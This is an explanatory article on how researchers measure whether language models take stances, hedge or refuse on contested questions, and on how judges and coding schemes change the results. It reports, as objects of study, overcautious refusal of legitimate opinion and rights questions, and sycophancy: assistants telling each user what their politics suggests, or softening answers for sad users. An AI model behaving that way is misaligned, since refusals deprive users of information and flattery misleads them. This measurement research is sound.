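# Measuring how often language models take a stance, hedge or decline on contested questions

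## What it means for a language model to take a stance, hedge or decline

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they power assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People ask these assistants about politics and morals, and some of their questions are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about them, mainly over values, and evidence alone does not settle them. A model may respond to such a question by taking a position, describing the positions people hold, qualifying its answer so heavily that little content remains, or declining to answer.

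The stance-taking rate, also called opinionatedness, is the share of a model's answers that commit to a position, whichever position it is. Much of the research on politics in language models instead measures direction of lean, which is the side a model favours. To measure the stance-taking rate, a researcher first has to decide what counts as committing to a position.

### Five answers to one question

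Take the question whether abortion should be legal. The table gives five invented answers, with the feature that defines each type.

| Type | Invented answer | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | "Yes. I think abortion should be legal in early pregnancy." | States a position as the model's own view |
| One side stated as fact | "Abortion takes a human life, so the law has to forbid it." | States a position as simply correct, without presenting it as a view |
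| Hedged preference | "This is very hard and I may be wrong, but with many exceptions I might lean slightly towards keeping it legal." | States a position and weakens it with caveats, concessions or uncertainty |
| Both-sides answer | "Supporters point to a woman's authority over her own body. Opponents point to the life of the fetus. People weigh these differently." | Describes opposing positions and endorses none |
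| Refusal | "I'd prefer not to discuss whether abortion should be legal." | Declines the request |

The endorsement and the statement of fact take opposite sides but count equally toward the stance-taking rate. A search for first-person phrases would miss the statement of fact because it doesn't contain "I think". The political scientist Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, asked six assistants almost the same question and used a separate category for answers like this, which present a position as the obvious or consensus view.

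Hedging is a matter of degree. The hedged preference in the table still leans towards legality, and Timoneda's rules count it as a position because a commitment counts "even if hedged or brief". With a few more caveats it would no longer count, but no particular wording marks that point. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people as a breach of honesty. It does allow Claude to keep an opinion to itself, so Claude may openly decline to share a view on abortion.

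Studies disagree most about the both-sides answer. Timoneda counts it as a refusal unless the assistant presents the balance as its own view. Under this test, "I think this is a real toss-up" is a middle position and "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" is a refusal, even if the same arguments follow. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, count both-sides answers separately from refusals. They call the practice reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls, and treat it as the desired response to political opinion questions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave both-sides answers to 99.3 percent of their opinion questions. Most of those answers would probably have counted as refusals under Timoneda's test.

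An assistant can also give an evasive answer, which neither does what the user asked nor openly declines. Fisher and colleagues call this avoidance. In their example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18. A factual reply can still come close to a stance, since some readers will take a statement that schools currently receive 30 percent as an endorsement of that figure. Appeals to the law can be similarly ambiguous. Timoneda also asked about Catalan independence, and his rules classify the answer that the matter belongs "within the constitutional framework" as leaning towards Spanish unity, although an assistant might give it to stay out of the dispute.

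### How often, which way and how consistently

Timoneda gives an example of three assistants that behave differently but can get the same average score. A researcher places answers about abortion on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The first assistant always refuses to answer, and the researcher records each refusal as a 5. The second always endorses a compromise. The third tells liberal users that abortion should be legal and conservative users that it should not. All three can average 5. Timoneda leaves refusals off the scale in his main analysis because an assistant that declines to judge between two sides does not necessarily hold a moderate view.

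Researchers can use the stance-taking rate to identify an assistant that always refuses, but not to distinguish one that always compromises from one that always flatters the user, since both always take a stance. To distinguish those two, researchers need to measure consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same answer when the wording, the occasion or the user changes. Direction of lean is a separate measure that applies only to answers that take a side.

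A model can be highly consistent but seldom take a stance. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues around the Swedish election. GPT was the most predictable model, with at least half of its texts falling into one category on 84 issues. On 77 of those issues, the category was neutral or ambivalent text. Grok wrote mostly supportive text on 50 issues. Supportive text agrees with a proposition as worded, and the propositions pointed in various political directions, so the count does not show whether Grok leans left or right.

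Frequent agreement can look like political preference in other settings too. When models reacted to politicians' social media posts in *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), DictaLM never expressed opposition to any political group, and EuroLLM showed more support than opposition towards every group. A model that gives a clear answer may also change it when the question is reworded. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three paraphrased versions of each question. Every model changed its stance at least once, and Mistral reversed its stance in 11 cases.

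### An opinion in its own voice and an argument on request

If a user asks an assistant for the strongest possible speech in favour of banning abortion and the assistant writes it, the speech takes a side, but the assistant has not given an opinion. Anthropic distinguishes between sincere and performative assertions. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. An assertion is performative when both parties know that it does not directly express the speaker's own view, as in persuasive essays, brainstorming and role play.

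OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) draws a similar line. Its list of biases includes political opinions that a model presents as its own and asymmetric coverage, which means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for a single side. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions but still make the best case for most viewpoints on request, well enough that the people who hold them would recognise it.

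Two published refusal rates for Claude show how much the result depends on the request. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used tasks that included persuasive essays, stories and jokes, and defined refusal as declining to help or to discuss a viewpoint. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of the time. Timoneda asked for the assistant's own answer on abortion, counted both-sides answers as refusals, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time. These are different versions of Claude, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean that behaviour changed between them. In *MillStone* (2025), the older Claude Opus 4 already refused often when a neutral prompt explicitly asked it to take a stance, while other models rarely refused.

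A neutrally worded request, such as "write a short essay about abortion laws", falls between these two cases. The essay may favour one side even though the user did not ask for that side and the model did not say "I think". The Swedish study tested writing on neutrally worded issues, so its results are more direct evidence of a model's default behaviour than a commissioned speech would be, though they still do not amount to a stated opinion.

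### Contested and settled questions

Timoneda asked several kinds of questions of the same six assistants: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time and the others refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time. When asked whether humans are the main cause of climate change and whether it is a serious threat, Gemma refused 16 percent of the time and the other five almost never did. On whether Nazism was evil, no assistant refused more than 1 percent of the time.

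In most of the climate answers, the assistant stated one side as fact, as in the second row of the table above. Judged only by form, all six assistants were more opinionated on climate than on abortion. But an assistant that says human activity causes most of the warming is reporting a finding, one that measurements could have refuted but have confirmed. An assistant that answers the abortion question has to decide for itself how to weigh a woman's authority over her own body against the life of a fetus, because no measurement can settle that.

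Moral agreement can settle a question, as evidence can. The condemnation of Nazism rests on near-universal moral agreement, and Anthropic allows for this when it asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Balance is a fault when a question is settled, and Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which a model misleads the user about the merits of a less credible view by giving it equal standing.

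Many topics include both kinds of question. The cause of global warming is a matter of evidence, a carbon tax is a contested policy, and the seriousness of the threat involves some of each. Timoneda's climate question combines cause and seriousness. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing how a model should respond, but they name "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as a query that such a tree handles badly, because people interpret the tree's steps differently.

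Researchers therefore have to sort the questions before they count answers. Timoneda did so in a registered plan, using opinion surveys for abortion, the report of the UN's climate panel for warming, and the Nuremberg judgments and the Genocide Convention for Nazism. Fisher and colleagues decided that opinion questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights call for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a both-sides answer to 68.8 percent of them, which they considered too cautious. But the Declaration also covers asylum and property, and a researcher who thinks the scope of those rights is contested would judge some of the same answers appropriate.

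How questions are sorted affects the rates as well as the verdicts. In Timoneda's data, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in about 8 percent of its abortion answers and GPT-5.5 in about 93 percent, while both took a position in nearly every climate answer. A test that pooled the two topics equally would report stance-taking rates of about 54 and 97 percent, which would halve the difference between the models.

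### How an assistant comes to decline

Claude Opus 4.8, which often refused to answer questions about abortion, refused only 1 percent of the time when Timoneda asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The model can therefore commit to an answer, and its refusals on abortion come from training and from what a developer adds afterwards.

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. At this stage it can continue almost any line of argument but has no settled habit of answering questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. The developer then trains it on prompts paired with good responses, which teaches it to answer. Next, the model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first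 to give answers that the second scores highly. If the rankers prefer, or are instructed to prefer, an answer on abortion that presents both sides, the model learns to give one, and it can do the same on questions whose answers nobody ranked.

Anthropic has published an example of such a preference. Since early 2024 it has rewarded its models for matching written character traits, one of which is to discuss perspectives on abortion, gun control and immigration "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides".

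A developer can also steer an assistant after training through the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic put its rules on even-handedness into the system prompt of its own chat service and reports that the prompt can make a substantial difference, although Claude sometimes departs from it. Businesses that build products on Claude don't have to follow those rules, and they may instruct it to decline certain questions. The same trained model can therefore take stances at different rates on Anthropic's website and in another company's product.

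Separate software may block a request before the model receives it, or alter the answer before the user sees it. Such safeguards can work unevenly. Timoneda cites a finding by Urman and Makhortykh that Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Developers disclose only part of what they do, so an outsider who sees a refusal usually cannot tell which step produced it.

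### Why the rate matters

Conversations with AI systems can shift people's policy attitudes and candidate preferences, according to experiments that Timoneda reviews. That is an argument for reticence in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But a refusal can also keep members of a minority from learning their rights, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased even if it never states an opinion.

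Every option carries some risk for the developer. If the assistant answers a question about abortion directly, critics can quote the answer as the company's position. If it agrees with each user, the company tells different people different things. If it refuses, the product becomes less useful. OpenAI focuses on trust, arguing that people can learn from ChatGPT only if they trust it to be objective.

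Researchers need to know how often a model takes a stance to judge how much evidence supports any claim about which way it leans. In Timoneda's experiment, all 900 of Gemma's responses on abortion were refusals, so they provide no evidence of a lean in either direction. His estimate of how much Claude's position on abortion shifts with the user is based on 65 answers, compared with 649 for GPT-5.5.

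## Turning answers into rates: categories, formulas and graders

Researchers turn answers into rates by sorting them into categories and dividing the number in each category by the total. Studies differ mainly in how they sort the answers, including which categories they use. Most use an LLM judge, a language model that sorts or scores another model's answers by following written instructions.

### Four coding schemes

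In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) graded texts that models wrote about political issues such as capitalism and AI regulation. Their scale runs from 1, for a text that gives only the favourable side, to 5, for a text that gives only the unfavourable side. Texts graded 2 or 4 overwhelmingly favour one side (about 90 percent) but briefly mention the other, which the researchers call hedging. A 3 is for neutral or ambivalent texts, which either describe the issue plainly or give pros and cons roughly equally. Refusals to write the text get a separate label. A text that gives 70 percent of its space to one side doesn't fit the scale well, because it is too lopsided for a 3 and too balanced for a 2 or 4. The instructions rule out a 3 for texts with a clear tendency, so the judge would presumably choose 2 or 4.

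SpeechMap, an open project that tracks what models will and won't write, asks them to write contentious speech. Its judge labels each response complete, evasive or denial, which roughly mean that the model did what the user asked, responded without doing it, or refused. These labels measure compliance, so a fierce speech for an abortion ban and a fierce speech against it both count as complete.

Timoneda sorts answers in two steps. The judge first decides whether an answer takes a position, refuses, or asserts a default, which means stating one side as if it were correct. Unless the answer is a refusal, the judge then scores it from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal with no exceptions, 5 is a compromise such as legality up to a cutoff, and 10 means legal in all cases. Hedging moves a score towards 5 only when it "materially dilutes the commitment", so a reluctant yes and a confident yes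 can get the same label and the same score. This makes the scheme a poor measure of how often a model hedges.

Anthropic's test sends a model two requests on one topic from opposing political sides and scores the answers in three ways. The even-handedness score compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low. A second score records whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, for example with "however" or "although", and a third records refusals. An essay can comply with a request and still mention the other side, and separate scores record both facts, while a single label would record only one. OpenAI also scores refusals separately from the other biases on its list.

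### One answer, four codes

Suppose a model responds in all four tests with exactly the both-sides answer on abortion from the previous section: "Supporters point to a woman's authority over her own body. Opponents point to the life of the fetus. People weigh these differently." The requests in the table are invented, but each is a type that its test uses.

| Scheme | Request | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
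| Röttger and colleagues | Write a short text about abortion | 3, neutral or ambivalent | It gives both sides about equal weight |
| SpeechMap | Write a speech for an abortion ban | Evasive | It responds, but it isn't the speech |
| Timoneda | Should abortion be legal? | Refusal | It attributes both views to other people |
| Anthropic | Would you support an abortion ban? | No refusal, opposing perspectives present | It discusses the issue and presents both sides |

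Some of this variation is reasonable, because a balanced text gives the first user what they wanted but not the second, who asked for a speech. The last two requests, however, are nearly the same question, and their codes differ because the definitions differ. A model that answered every such question this way would have a refusal rate of 100 percent under Timoneda's rules and probably 0 percent under Anthropic's, though a strict grader might object that the text gives no yes or no answer.

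If the model added that it saw the question as a toss-up, the refusal would count as a position under Timoneda's rules, but it would still be a 3 under Röttger and colleagues' scheme and evasive under SpeechMap's.

### From labels to rates

The share of any category is the number of answers in it divided by the number of answers. The stance-taking rate, S, adds up the categories that commit to a position:

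S = answers that take a position ÷ all answers

In a pilot study, Röttger and colleagues labelled 500 answers by hand. They gave 137 answers a 1, 63 a 2, 93 a 3, 56 a 4 and 91 a 5, and marked 60 as refusals. The four one-sided categories add up to 347, so S is 69 percent. Neutral texts make up 19 percent and refusals 12 percent. If the researcher leaves refusals out of the total, the rate rises to 79 percent (347 of 440). Both rates are legitimate, but only the first covers everything a user might receive.

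In Timoneda's scheme, S includes both answers that take a position and answers that assert a default. It also includes compromises that the model presents as its own view, which Röttger and colleagues would place in the neutral category. The two versions of S therefore aren't interchangeable, even for the same model. The other two schemes produce no stance-taking rate, since SpeechMap measures whether the model did the task and Anthropic has no category for committing to a position.

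The word "stance" can mislead here too, because Röttger and colleagues say a model has a consistent stance on an issue when at least half of its answers share a label, even if that label is neutral. GPT-4o-mini met that test on 180 of 212 issues, but the shared label was favourable or unfavourable on only 111 of them. The test can also miss a clear tendency. If 45 percent of the answers on an issue were entirely favourable and another 45 percent mostly favourable, no label would reach half, although 90 percent of the answers would favour the same side.

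Another quantity, the mean position m, measures which way a model leans. It is the average score, on a scale from 0 to 10, of only the answers that take a position. If a model never takes one, m is undefined, which is why the cells for Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma are blank in Timoneda's table of positions on abortion for users who had revealed nothing about themselves.

### Scoring refusals at the midpoint

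Many researchers prefer one number per model, so they give each refusal a 5 and average everything:

overall mean = S·m + (1 − S)·5

Suppose a model takes a position in 10 percent of its answers, always at 9, and declines the rest, which are scored as 5. The overall mean is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4. On the abortion scale, 5.4 looks like a moderate view with a slight preference for legality, but whenever the model took a position, it said abortion should be legal in nearly all cases.

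The same formula can be written as 5 + S·(m − 5), so the overall mean's distance from the midpoint is proportional to how often the model takes a stance. A mean of 5.4 could come from a model that takes a stance 40 percent of the time and averages 6 when it does, or from one that always takes a stance and averages 5.4. The overall mean alone is therefore not enough to recover S and m.

The three assistants from Timoneda's example in the previous section all have an overall mean of 5. S is 0 percent for the one that always refuses and 100 percent for the compromiser and the flatterer. Those two also have the same m, 5, so a researcher has to calculate m separately for each group of users to tell them apart. The compromiser would score 5 with both liberals and conservatives, while the flatterer might score 9 with liberals and 1 with conservatives.

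One argument for scoring refusals at the midpoint is that a user who reads a both-sides answer may come away with something like a 5, so an average that includes refusals describes what the typical user reads. Timoneda calculated his results with and without refusals, and the choice made a large difference. He measures accommodation as the number of points a model's position moves when the user becomes one step more liberal on a five-step range. For DeepSeek on abortion, the figure was 1.53 points among answers that took a position and 0.36 with refusals scored at 5. For Claude, it fell from 0.30 to 0.02. For GPT-5.5, which rarely refused, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.70.

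Midpoint scoring can also exaggerate a difference. On climate change, where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, Gemma refused mainly when the user was a sceptic. Scoring those refusals at 5 puts them far below its usual answers near 10 and raises its accommodation figure from 0.20 to 0.69. Most of that increase comes from refusals that contained nothing against the consensus.

Some measures treat refusals as neutral without explicitly assigning them a midpoint. Röttger and colleagues compare models with voters by subtracting the share of unfavourable answers from the share of favourable ones. Neutral texts and refusals count towards neither share, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, the same as one that always writes balanced texts. The effect is small in their data on neutrally worded issues, where refusals rarely dominated.

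Another approach is to calculate deliberately extreme bounds on what the mean would have been if the model had answered every time. In the example with S at 10 percent and m at 9, the declined answers could have been anything from 0 to 10, so the overall mean would lie between 0.9 and 9.9, which is nearly the whole scale. Timoneda applied the same reasoning to his accommodation figures. GPT-5.5 refused only a few times on abortion, and its figure stays between 0.32 and 1.08, so it shows some accommodation even at the lower bound. Claude's could be anything from −2.55 to 2.59, a range that includes both strong accommodation and strong opposition to the user.

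### How many answers are enough

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a rate from a limited number of answers is an estimate. If a model takes a stance in 5 of 50 answers, the observed rate is 10 percent. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. If a model takes a stance in 5 of 50 answers, p is 0.1 and the interval runs from about 4 to 21 percent.

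Differences between models are even less certain. If a second model takes a stance in 10 of its 50 answers, its observed rate is twice as high, but two models with identical underlying rates would show a gap that large about one time in six. A model that declined all 50 times could still have an underlying stance rate of up to about 7 percent. Narrowing the range around a 10 percent rate to roughly 3 percentage points either way takes almost 400 answers.

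These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Timoneda collected three answers from each conversation, and a model that declined had often already declined earlier in the same conversation. Three such answers carry less information than three from separate conversations. When he recalculated his estimates to allow for this, most of the uncertainty ranges for accommodation widened, but no conclusion about accommodation changed at the usual 5 percent threshold.

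The mean position is usually less reliable than the rate because it uses only the answers that took a stance. Claude answered Timoneda's question about Catalan independence so rarely that its accommodation figure was based on ten answers. The figure was statistically significant when he combined both judges' gradings but not when he used Claude Opus 4.8's alone, and he draws no conclusion from it.

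A larger sample doesn't help if the prompts push the answers in one direction. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested two models on six topics with two kinds of prompt. One kind inserted the topic into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on" followed by a phrase. For the other, a language model wrote complete prompts that imitated real users. The two kinds produced systematically different stance estimates for the same model, most visibly when the prompt was supposed to be neutral. The templates pushed the estimates toward the phrase in the slot. Röttger and colleagues also use templates, but theirs come from real requests for writing help. Chalkidis's annotators found templates somewhat more natural in that kind of request than in requests for information or opinions.

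### Checking an LLM judge against people

Human coders can't read every answer these studies collect. Röttger and colleagues generated more than 25 million answers and used 500 hand-labelled ones to choose a judge for the rest. Two of the researchers labelled those 500 and disagreed on only 14, which a third settled. This unusually close agreement suggests that the categories are clear to people who know the scheme well.

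They tried 13 language models as graders, with eight versions of the grading instructions. The best combination used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and reached a macro F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines the share of answers given a label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving the label that get it. Macro F1 averages this over the categories, so that rare ones count as much as common ones, and a perfect grader scores 1. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, as the same Llama model scored only 0.62 with the worst version.

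In most of its errors, the judge confused "only" with "mostly". Merging those labels raised the score to 0.88, and the judge almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one. It achieved these results even though the published instructions contain a copying error that describes a typical 4 as a core example of a 2. The judge's figures are therefore more reliable on which side a text takes than on whether it hedges.

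Timoneda's check against a human was narrower, covering only one model and one topic. Before the main experiment, he scored answers about abortion from a pilot with an earlier GPT model and kept 700 after removing doubtful cases. His two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, later labelled 527 of these as refusals and disagreed on the label of another 28, which left 145 with judge scores to compare with his. On those, the average of the judges' scores correlated with his at 0.74 and came within one point of his score 78 percent of the time. The pilot model never argued for restricting abortion, so all the scores fell in the upper half of the scale, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation.

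The 555 answers that the judges left out matter more for the stance-taking rate. Timoneda had given 347 of them a 5 and the other 208 a 6 or 7. He takes this as a sign that the judges' exclusions fall around the neutral point. That is fair as far as direction is concerned, but it also means that a human reader saw a slight lean in more than a third of the excluded answers. If those 208 counted as stances, S in the pilot would rise from 21 percent to about 50 percent. Much of the rate in this sample therefore depended on whether the definition of a position includes a slight lean.

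### How well judges agree with each other

In the main experiment, Timoneda's two judges gave the same label to 93.9 percent of answers. Raw agreement can flatter judges, because two judges who both use one label most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Timoneda's judges had a kappa of 0.885 overall, which implies chance agreement of about 47 percent. On abortion, where answers were more varied than on settled questions, kappa was 0.887. On Nazism, the judges agreed on 98 percent of labels but had a kappa of only 0.249, because nearly every answer took a position and they would have agreed about 97 percent of the time by chance. Such a topic is a poor test of whether judges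 can recognise a refusal, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were bad at the task.

They agreed least on climate change, at 88.6 percent, because they often disagreed about whether to label a statement of the scientific consensus a position or a default. These disagreements do not affect S, which counts both labels.

Disagreements between the judges over refusals affect S. Timoneda leaves out answers whose labels the judges dispute, which gives a rate of 25 percent for how often Mistral took a position on Catalan independence. The rate is 33 percent using only GPT-5.5's labels and 24 percent using only Claude Opus 4.8's. On abortion, GPT-5.5 also labelled fewer answers as refusals than Claude did for five of the six models, including the judges themselves, and the two judges' counts were the same for Gemma. This pattern suggests that the judges have different thresholds for what counts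 as a position, rather than that either favours its own answers.

The gap was much larger for the harmless topic of pineapple on pizza. When users had revealed no preference, DeepSeek refused to take a position 90 percent of the time by the two-judge method, but 18 percent of the time when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The judges differed in whether they classified a joking non-answer as expressing a view. Timoneda doesn't base any claims on these figures.

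Two judges can also both misscore an answer if neither has the information it needs. Timoneda's judges saw each answer without the question before it. When a user asked whether Nazism was evil and demanded a straight answer, most models replied "Yes". In context, that is total condemnation, a 10 on his scale. Without the question, one judge often scored it 5 and the other 0, for an average of 2.5. Gemma's average after the user's last demand was 5.26, which made it look as though its condemnation had weakened under pressure. Timoneda used a rule to correct the scores for such short answers, and the average rose to 10.

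### Anthropic's judge and its human comparison

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its test of political bias and repeated part of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness for 92 percent of the pairs they both graded, and with Claude Opus 4.1 for 94 percent. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time.

These are raw percentages, so some of the agreement is due to chance. The six tested models averaged about 90 percent on even-handedness. If both judges passed 90 percent of pairs, they would agree on 82 percent by chance. Their 92 percent agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.56, a more modest level of agreement than the raw figure suggests. This estimate is rough because the pass rates in the regraded sample may have differed.

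Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different judges gave the tested models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. The differences between these correlations are too small to make much of. If each correlation rests on one score for each of six models, the 95 percent interval around 0.76 runs from slightly below 0 to 0.97. Still, the lowest correlation is for opposing perspectives, the score closest to hedging, which fits the trouble Röttger and colleagues' judge had separating "only" from "mostly".

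In an appendix covering 250 prompts that GPT-5 regraded, Anthropic examined the disagreements by hand. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs down because that answer hadn't engaged with the request. The both-sides text on abortion from the table above might therefore pass with one grader and fail with the other, even though both were following Anthropic's instructions.

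In Anthropic's figures, models agree with each other more than people do, but this doesn't show that they grade better, because models can share a mistake. Chalkidis asked three people and three language models to rank prompts by how likely it was that a real person had typed them. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.65 and the people 0.21. When the prompts asked for an opinion, the models ranked a machine-written prompt first 59 percent of the time and a genuine one first 26 percent of the time. The people more often put the genuine prompt first. Judging whether a prompt is real is a different task from judging whether an answer takes a stance, but the result is a good reason to keep checking model judges against human coders.

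### What happened when SpeechMap changed its judge

SpeechMap offers the largest direct comparison of two judges. It switched from OpenAI's GPT-4o to xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, mainly because this cut the average cost of judging a model from $9.91 to $0.66. It then regraded all of its roughly 569,000 responses from 269 models.

Before the switch, SpeechMap compared several candidate judges on 400 responses. Most of them agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80 percent. The sample contained a much larger share of evasive responses than the full collection, and these were the hardest to judge. Some responses openly refused and then delivered exactly what the user asked for. In the full collection, only about 31,000 labels, or 5 percent, changed.

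Around 97 percent of the changes were into or out of the evasive category. Only 7.3 percent of responses were evasive under the old judge, and about a third of those got a different label under the new one. Because a similar number of responses moved into the category, its share rose only to 7.4 percent. The share of complete responses also stayed close to 64 percent. Direct switches between complete and denial were rare, at fewer than 900.

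SpeechMap considers the overall effect minor, which is true of the averages. But stable overall scores were one of its conditions for choosing a new judge, so the small average change is partly a result of that choice. Scores for individual models changed much more. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini rose from 53.7 to 64.3 percent complete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9 to 29.0 percent. Anthropic's average across its models fell from 42.9 to 39.3 percent, enough to swap places with Alibaba in the ranking of developers.

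The new judge graded the same stored responses, so none of these models had changed. Someone comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6's old score with a later model's new one could mistake a difference of up to six points, caused by the change of judge, for a change in behaviour. SpeechMap kept both sets of labels, so researchers can compare versions under a single judge.

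## Hedging words and how readers respond to them

A program can measure hedging by counting words such as "perhaps" and "might", which takes less computation than having an LLM judge read and label whole answers. Linguists call these words hedges, and words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly" and "definitely", boosters. According to the linguist Ken Hyland, writers use devices like these to express a stance towards a text's content or its reader. *Cross-Cultural Variation in the Use of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse* (2016), which draws on his work, adds that hedges and boosters help academic writers separate fact from opinion and show how firmly they commit to a claim.

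Writers can use the same hedge for different reasons. Someone who writes that a tax "might" reduce emissions may doubt that it will, or may be sure that it will but want to sound courteous to a reader who disagrees.

### Which words count

The simplest hedge detector searches a text for words on a list, and researchers disagree about which words belong on it. *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of how models change their answers when they meet counterarguments, uses 25 words and phrases. Fifteen mark contrast or concession, such as "but", "however" and "granted", and the rest are closer to doubt, such as "perhaps" and "unclear". The program looks for these strings anywhere in the text, so unless it has a further safeguard, it will also find "but" inside "contribute" and "though" inside "thought". The study treats the lists as rough proxies.

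*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) separately counts modal words such as "may", "could" and "perhaps", expressions of first-person doubt such as "I believe", and contrast words such as "however", because introducing a counterargument is different from weakening a claim. Even the modal count is only an upper limit on hedging, since "may" can express permission and "could" can express ability.

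Longer lists can include terms that don't hedge. For a study of clinical notes, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two earlier sources into a list of 536 hedging terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of the terms made a sentence less certain, 104 made no difference and 46, including "definitely" and "always", made it more certain. Counting all 536 would therefore treat some boosters as hedges. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found its own list of boosters less reliable because it included "so", "right" and "well", common words with many other uses.

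Some detection systems try to classify a response as a whole. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes one that classifies whether each response in a political interview clearly answers the question. Its labels cover clarity, not intent, so we can't tell from them whether a politician was dodging or had no view.

### Counting the hedges in one answer

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, and a model gives the four-sentence answer in the table. The two middle columns show how many hedges each sentence contains, counted first with the full list from *Who Flips?* and then with the modal words from the argumentation study.

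| Sentence | Full list | Modals only | What the words do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The death penalty may deter some murders, but the evidence is unclear." | 3 | 1 | Express doubt about a fact |
| "Perhaps it isn't for me to say whether any crime deserves death." | 1 | 1 | Avoid judging a value |
| "States may currently set their own rules." | 1 | 1 | Describe a permission |
| "If I had to choose, I might abolish it." | 1 | 1 | Soften a preference |

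The answer has 40 words, so the full list gives 15 hedges per 100 words and the modal list gives 10. The modal list finds one hedge in each of the four sentences, although the third isn't hedged. It also treats the doubt in the first sentence, which better data on executions and murder rates could remove, the same as doubt about whether a crime deserves death, which no data could settle.

The last sentence politely states a preference. If the model had written "If I had to choose, I might pick either", it would have expressed no preference, but both counts would have been the same.

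A count of hedging words can rank an answer that takes a position as more hedged than one that takes none. The hedged preference on abortion from the first section ("I may be wrong, but with many exceptions I might lean slightly towards keeping it legal") contains three hedges from the full list but counts as a position under Timoneda's rules. The both-sides answer, which says what supporters and opponents point to, takes no position and contains no hedges from the list.

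Hedges are a weak guide to uncertainty even on factual questions, where answers can be checked. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 against 40.2 percent), but the strength of the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

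How often a model hedges also depends on the user's emotional state. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) added an emotional state to the user's message and counted hedges per sentence in the reply. Hedging rose significantly in 35 of 49 comparisons across emotions and models, and it was higher when the user was sad, lonely or distressed. A user's sadness doesn't make a claim less certain, and the study's explanation for the extra hedging is that models soften their disagreement. This fits Hyland's point that writers use hedges to manage relations with the reader.

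### Grading the whole answer

An LLM judge can take context into account, but its instructions still have to define hedging. The judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) scores hedging from 1, for a clear and direct argument, to 5, for an answer so qualified that a reader can hardly find its position. Opposing arguments count as hedging, as do caveats and statements of uncertainty, so the both-sides answer on abortion would probably score near 5 even though it contains no hedging words.

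*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores hedging from 0 to 4 and treats it as a good quality, because it shows the other person that the speaker doesn't regard a claim as absolute. The judge gives no credit for empty filler, but its examples of hedging include "I think". By that standard, "I think abortion should be legal in early pregnancy" is slightly hedged, although it is also an explicit endorsement.

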